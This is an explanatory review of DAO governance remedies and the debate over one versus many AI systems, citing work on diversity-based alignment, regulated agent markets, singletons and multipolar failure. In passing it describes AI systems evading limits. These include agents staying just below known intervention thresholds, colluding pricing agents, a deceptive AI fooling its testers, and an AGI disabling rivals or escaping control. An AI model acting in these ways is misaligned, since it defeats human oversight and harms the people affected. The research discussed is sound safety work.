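Many DAOs also give a small group emergency powers. Approved decisions often take effect only after a set delay, which gives members time to spot a mistake or an attack. The delay helps only if someone can cancel the decision, and that power often belongs to a small council or a few people with special keys. These groups can react faster than a general vote, but they are also a second center of control, and a DAO with widely spread votes may still depend on them in a crisis.

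### Delegates, caps and square roots

Delegation, the most common remedy for low turnout, brings in people who would not otherwise take part. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that in ENS, a DAO that manages blockchain names, about 60% of token holders on average were represented in votes, directly or through a delegate. But many of the delegates that ENS created when it first gave out tokens never voted.

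Delegation also concentrates votes among a few delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) compares what members of 14 DAOs wrote in discussion forums with their delegates' records, and finds that the two often did not match. It attributes part of this mismatch to websites that list delegates in order of voting power, which brings more votes to those who already have the most. It proposes recommending delegates who share a member's interests, as some election websites match voters with parties. Members can usually change delegates, but this does little to hold delegates accountable if members don't know how they voted.

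Other remedies change how tokens become votes. Under quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 100 tokens give 10 votes. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that this improves both the Gini and the Nakamoto coefficient. A cap limits the votes per account. Another remedy is a citizen assembly, a group of members chosen by lot who study an issue and decide or advise on it.

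All three work well in theory but share a weakness. Blockchains let people open accounts without identifying themselves, so a rich member can pose as many poor ones. Under quadratic voting, a member who spreads *T* tokens equally over *n* accounts gets *n* · √(*T*/*n*) = √(*nT*) votes, so the total grows with every new account. The table applies each rule to the 48 members in the example. In the last column, the largest holder has spread 30 tokens over 30 accounts and no one else has split theirs.

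| Rule | Largest holder's share of votes | Members needed for a majority | Largest holder's share with 30 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| At most five votes per account | 8% | 19 | 35% |
| Quadratic voting | 10% | 20 | 37% |
| Assembly drawn by lot from all accounts | 2% of seats on average | 25 seats if all 48 sit | 39% of seats on average |

Each remedy makes power much more equal if every account belongs to a different person. If one member cheats by using several accounts, that member has more power than under one token, one vote, because the rule still limits the other large holders. The proof about quadratic voting is correct, but it takes the list of members as given.

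Checking identities makes this harder because a cheat then has to pay real people to use their identities. But the checks require someone all the members trust to decide who counts as a person. That authority could exclude opponents or admit friends, so equal voting may depend on a central institution that the DAO's founders wanted to avoid. There is little evidence on how caps and assemblies perform in working DAOs, so it is too early to say which remedy works best.

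### Validators and AI agents

AI agents have so far played little part in these votes. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes their role in blockchain governance as "largely a blueprint", even with data extended to September 2026. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralized governance either. The evidence from Ethereum and the DAOs therefore applies to AI agents only by analogy.

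Ethereum's safeguards rely on validators all running the same transactions under exact rules. Two correct programs must get the same result, so any disagreement means that one is wrong. Most work for AI agents has no such rules, and two competent agents can disagree about an investment or a news story without either having made an error. Penalties are also harder to apply to agents. The Ethereum network can destroy a validator's deposit if there is proof that it voted for two conflicting blocks. An agent's owner could put down a deposit too, but bad advice is much harder to prove than a double vote.

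Validators can repeat every task because each check takes little time and computation. A team of agents that did all its work several times would lose much of the benefit of dividing it up.

The arithmetic of voting thresholds does apply to AI agents. If 100 agents vote under a two-thirds rule and 70 of them run on the same model, a flaw in that model can by itself decide the outcome. The other 30 may not object, since different models often make the same mistakes. An owner who wants protection from faulty models should therefore count the share of votes, or of important positions, that depends on each model, because using five models helps little if one of them runs the hub.

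False identities may be a worse problem for agents than for people, because software is easy to copy. Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations under a new standard for giving agents blockchain identities. The count does not show how many owners these agents have. If each registered agent had one vote, an owner who added 530,267 more could outvote all the others.

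## One AI project or many

The companies and governments that build advanced AI share few rules, unlike Ethereum's validators, which all follow one set. Researchers disagree about whether these AI projects should stay separate or merge. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any task people routinely do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

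Suppose ten AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous. The chance that all ten are dangerous is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is dangerous is 65%. Ten systems are far safer than one if the safe systems can stop a dangerous one, but having only one is safer if a single dangerous system can do irreparable harm before the others react. Much of the disagreement is about which of these conditions is closer to the truth.

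### From "no control" to "many systems"

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that people should instead rely on AI systems with different goals to keep one another in check. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares this to a natural ecosystem, in which variety makes the whole more resilient. The argument has four steps:

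1. A generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. No method can predict what every such system will do.
3. People therefore cannot guarantee that such a system is aligned. A central AI overseer doesn't solve the problem, because it is one more system that nobody can fully predict.
4. Systems with different goals are unlikely to all turn harmful together, so rivalry can provide some of the protection that control cannot.

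The proof of the second step uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The paper's *Supplementary Information* describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs another program in the background. The agent's answers settle if the program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A method that could determine, for every agent, whether its answers will settle would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

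This proof rules out a test that works on every possible agent, but leaves open building a particular agent whose behavior people can guarantee. Similarly, no single method can decide whether every program stops, but a programmer can prove that a program that counts to ten does. The proof also covers only whether an agent's answers settle, and they can settle on a harmful one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) had already reached a similar result for alignment itself, and cites others for containing an AI system and for ruling out harm. These results also concern methods that would have to work for every system.

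The fourth step does not follow from the proof. A group of agents is also a computation, so by the same reasoning nobody can predict in general whether its members will keep one another in check. According to the supplement, steering an AI's behavior is "equally impossible", which would apply whether people or other AI systems do the steering. The supplement's claim that joint failure becomes exponentially less likely as agents are added depends on a separate assumption that the agents are independent, and current models share too many errors for that. Competing agents may also protect one another, as pricing agents did when they kept prices high.

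Other researchers who doubt that perfect alignment is possible draw different conclusions. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) calls perfect alignment a mistaken goal, partly because there is no unique set of human values to align with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recommends adding political and institutional measures to the technical work. Someone could also accept the impossibility result and prefer a single, closely supervised system, on the grounds that one unpredictable system is easier to watch than many.

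### Ten debates

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having AI models debate ten ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In one group, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models into extreme positions. The other group consisted of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to provoke the rest. Each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes or when the models began to repeat themselves.

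The researchers analyzed 1,029 comments with an index of how stable each agent's opinion was. The index weights a comment's meaning at 40%, its emotional tone at 30% and the complexity of its text at 30%. By this measure, the open models changed their opinions much more often than the commercial models. The open models' comments also formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial models. The researchers interpret this variety as resilience, because a group with many opinions is less likely to converge on a harmful one.

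But the two groups differed in several ways. The models were different, and the open ones faced two AI provocateurs while the commercial ones faced a single human. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the greater variety among the open models partly to the extra provocateur.

The earlier version also reports that two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs. This is a serious problem for the theory, because others may be able to talk such a model into a harmful position as easily as out of one. The researchers also argue that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they went wrong. That is plausible, but the debates only tested attempts to push the models toward extreme positions, not attempts to bring them back.

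The debates also did not require any agent to stop another from doing something. The researchers measured changes in what the models wrote, and did not compare a diverse group with a single system or a central controller. The experiment shows that some models are easier to influence than others, but it does not show that an ecosystem of them would be safe.

There is better evidence that diversity helps with discovery. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of stomach ulcers. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied teams of AI agents would also search more widely and settle less quickly on a wrong answer. In science, one success can make up for many failed attempts,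 but the same variety can be dangerous where safety is at stake, because a single failure may do more harm than all the successes do good.

### A market with rules

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues expect general ability to appear first in a network of specialized agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". No single agent would be generally intelligent, but a network with enough different skills might be able to do anything a person can.

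A network might reach that point without anyone noticing, because each model in it could pass its own tests. The change could also be sudden, for example if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at choosing agents for each task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that can do tasks none of their members can do alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

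They also think this kind of AGI, a market of agents, may be easier to govern than a single powerful model is to align. The reasoning inside a single model is hard to inspect, but transactions between agents are out in the open, where rules can apply to them.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes such a market as a "sandbox economy", which can be more or less separate from the human economy. They expect that, by default, it will grow unplanned with few barriers between the two, so a crash among agents could spread to the human economy. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, so they favor a partial barrier, such as giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money.

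Each opening in the barrier that makes the market useful can also let harm out. Requiring human approval for important actions is one safeguard, but agents may request approvals faster than people can review them. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes many other safeguards, most of which need some central authority.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What needs a central authority |
|---|---|---|
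| Identity | Each agent has a cryptographic ID tied to its legal owner | Keeping the directory and deciding who may enter |
| Audit | A tamper-proof record lets investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents | Many computers could keep the record, but somebody needs the power to investigate and act |
| Reputation | Agents that break trust lose access to work | Anyone could rate agents, but excluding one from the whole market takes a common decision |
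| Deposits | An agent puts up money before risky work and loses it if it was negligent | An independent judge, possibly an AI, has to decide what counts as negligence |
| Circuit breakers | A surge in activity triggers higher fees, limits on requests or a complete pause | Monitoring the whole market and stopping every agent in it |
| Fees for harm | An agent pays more to add repetitive information to a shared database | Setting the fee and collecting it from everyone |

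Competing private firms could do some of the enforcement. Tomašev and colleagues mention "regulatory markets", in which licensed auditors and insurers compete to check agents. A public authority would still have to license them and set the goals.

The rules must also keep competition from favoring careless developers. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers who can't tell which agents are safe will choose those that skip the checks. Safety certificates could let careful developers charge more, but only if the certificates are reliable. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the risk of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

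They also accept that too much centralization would make the market vulnerable to capture. Powerful people, or a network of agents that had become an AGI, could take over the institutions that enforce the rules, then switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They suggest keeping the exact conditions that trigger an intervention secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. But this secrecy makes capture harder to detect, since participants who don't know the conditions can't easily tell whether the authority is applying them fairly.

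The proposal spreads the work among many agents but concentrates much of the enforcement. Most of its safeguards have not been tested as a system, and it does not fully solve the problem of capture.

### One Western project or several

The same tension arises over who should build AGI. Some plans would merge the leading Western efforts into one project, probably close to the US government. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organization Forethought calls a rough research note, examines the consequences.

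| Issue | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | There is no Western rival to beat, so less pressure to neglect safety | Regulation could also slow the race, and rivals may compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could create a longer lead and time to pause | China might pool its efforts too, and a large project may be slow and bureaucratic |
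| Concentration of power | Good design could include checks and balances | Rivals can expose misconduct and give more people access to advanced AI |
| Information security | There are fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them | A single project is a bigger prize and may attract earlier and more serious attacks |

The effect of a single project on racing with China is especially hard to predict. A longer American lead would give the US time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI passes from human ability to superintelligence. But if politicians created the project to beat China, slowing down might be politically harder.

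Forethought thinks a single project's model would be harder to steal but a more tempting target. Centralization might therefore keep dangerous AI from small groups but not from China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive to steal it.

Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor that could detect whether it had secretly trained its AI to serve a few people. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. Officials could require it to share access or submit to oversight, but they could also reverse those policies. A company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive. There is a similar danger in the model of delegated leadership, where a leader of a large group had little to lose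 by exploiting a member.

The strongest reason to disagree is that this argument weighs the risk of concentrated power against other risks, which people estimate differently. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and note that many others put it higher. Someone who thinks that AI is likely to escape human control, or that stolen models could help small groups build weapons capable of ending civilization, might accept more concentrated power to reduce those risks. Forethought says several findings would change its view, including evidence that only a single project can be secure or that regulation cannot slow the race.

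Forethought also disagrees with the objection that the projects will merge anyway because training will become too expensive for more than one. If AGI brought in $250 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. (Competition might lower prices and shrink the total, so revenue would need to be comfortably more than twice the cost of one project.) Governments could get involved through contracts instead of a merger, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

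Forethought considers the number of projects less important than how well they are run. One of its proposals is a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Another keeps several developers but requires them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. Both combine competition with central control, but at different stages.

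### A singleton at its best

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton" goes much further than a merger of Western projects. A singleton is a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to its authority. That agency could be a superintelligent AI, a dictatorship, or a democratic world government.

The best argument for a singleton is that some technologies could let one reckless group cause a global catastrophe. Suppose 100 groups have such a technology, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5% in a year and 63% in ten years. If only one group had the technology, with the same annual risk, the chance over ten years would be about 1%. A singleton could also end arms races and protect shared resources, because no rival would gain when it held back. In *The Vulnerable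 World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that surviving some possible inventions would require effective global governance and very thorough policing.

In this example, a singleton would be safer even if it were fifty times as likely as one of the groups to cause a catastrophe in a given year. But the comparison covers only catastrophes of that kind. A singleton could also oppress people for a very long time, with no outside power to stop it, and a mistake in its goals might be permanent.

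*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that large institutions tend to stagnate, that a contest for supreme power favors ruthless people, and that a single center of power is an obvious target for attack or extortion. It also argues that a single organization would test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so a deceptive AI would have a better chance of fooling it. These are reasonable inferences from the history of human institutions, although a singleton, unlike any of them, would have no competitor.

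### When no AI disobeys

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how competition could end in disaster even if every AI did what its owner wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies replace their staff and then their managers with AI because it works faster. Companies that keep people in charge lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until nobody understands the whole system well enough to regulate it. These companies keep expanding production until they use up resources people need to live.

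No single company can prevent this by behaving well, since a competitor would take its place. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't prevent it either, because the owners are under the same pressure. So a variety of AI systems may not automatically protect people, which is a reason to want rules for the whole market, such as the fees and certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Critch's story depends on some competitive pressure that laws and customers fail to restrain, but companies have often accepted costly rules when their competitors had to follow them too. AI may also make agreements easier. Critch has studied agents that can read one another's code, which could let each agent verify that the others will keep a promise before it commits itself. Competing powers might then enforce a treaty without a world government, but this would help only if they signed it before competition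 removed the people who would want it.

### Whether several superintelligences could coexist

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a world with several superintelligences would be safer and whether it is likely. They call the second question the "polarity problem". On safety, they assume that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of being ruled by an aligned one. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned. Even unaligned AGIs might include people in their alliances, much as small countries can have influence in coalitions of states.

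The philosophers accept that this advantage would disappear if the AGIs fought long wars and people died in the crossfire. Their example also assumes that whether one AGI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If all the AGIs came from similar training and one flaw decided whether they were aligned, there would be a 10% chance that all of them were aligned and a 90% chance that none were. Humanity would then have no better odds with many AGIs than with one, and would also face the risk of war between them.

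To estimate how many would survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first AGI will try to disable all possible rivals permanently. The second AGI starts later and must prepare a defense before the attack arrives. The first therefore wins if

attack time < lag time + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AGI is behind the first. The time it takes an AGI to become powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defense equally.

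Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defense takes 3, and the second AGI starts preparing 60 days after the first. The first attacks on day 6, but the second's defense wouldn't be ready until day 63, so only one survives. With the same defense time, if an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the second has its defense ready on day 18, before the first can attack, and both survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect the first case is more realistic. Part of their reason comes from computer security. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker finds one at random. A defender who has fixed one at random stops the attack only 5% of the time, while a defender who has fixed 19 stops it 95% of the time. Defense therefore needs a large investment before it works well. They tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences, but under their own model that world may be hard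 to reach.

In the model, several AGIs are more likely to survive if the gap between the leading developers is smaller. Having more developers tends to reduce that gap, while merging the Western projects could widen the gap between them and everyone else. One of Forethought's proposals would reduce the gap directly by requiring the leading project to sell competitors the models it had trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. This would also spread dangerous abilities to more groups, which is what worries supporters of a singleton.

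### What present systems can test

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate now, and others depend on systems or institutions that do not exist.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Can present systems test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different AI systems fail independently | Supporters of diversity | Yes, and current models' errors overlap considerably |
| Other AI systems will stop a harmful one | Supporters of diversity | Yes, on a small scale |
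| Reputation and circuit breakers contain harm | Supporters of a regulated market | Yes, in simulated markets, though agents may behave differently when more is at stake |
| Safety measures lose customers | Critch, Tomašev and colleagues | Partly, by comparing prices and sales |
| Attacks are quicker to prepare than defenses | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Partly, in computer security |
| A project with overwhelming power would still obey its overseers | Supporters of one project | No, because no organization has had that much power |
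| A few aligned superintelligences could protect people from many others | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | No |

The second premise is the most important one that researchers could test soon. They could give one agent a motive and the means to damage a system it shares with other agents. They could then compare groups made up of copies of one model, a mixture of models, and a team under a supervisor. In some runs, the supervisor should be the harmful agent. Researchers would measure how often the other agents notice, whether they act in time, and how many join in.
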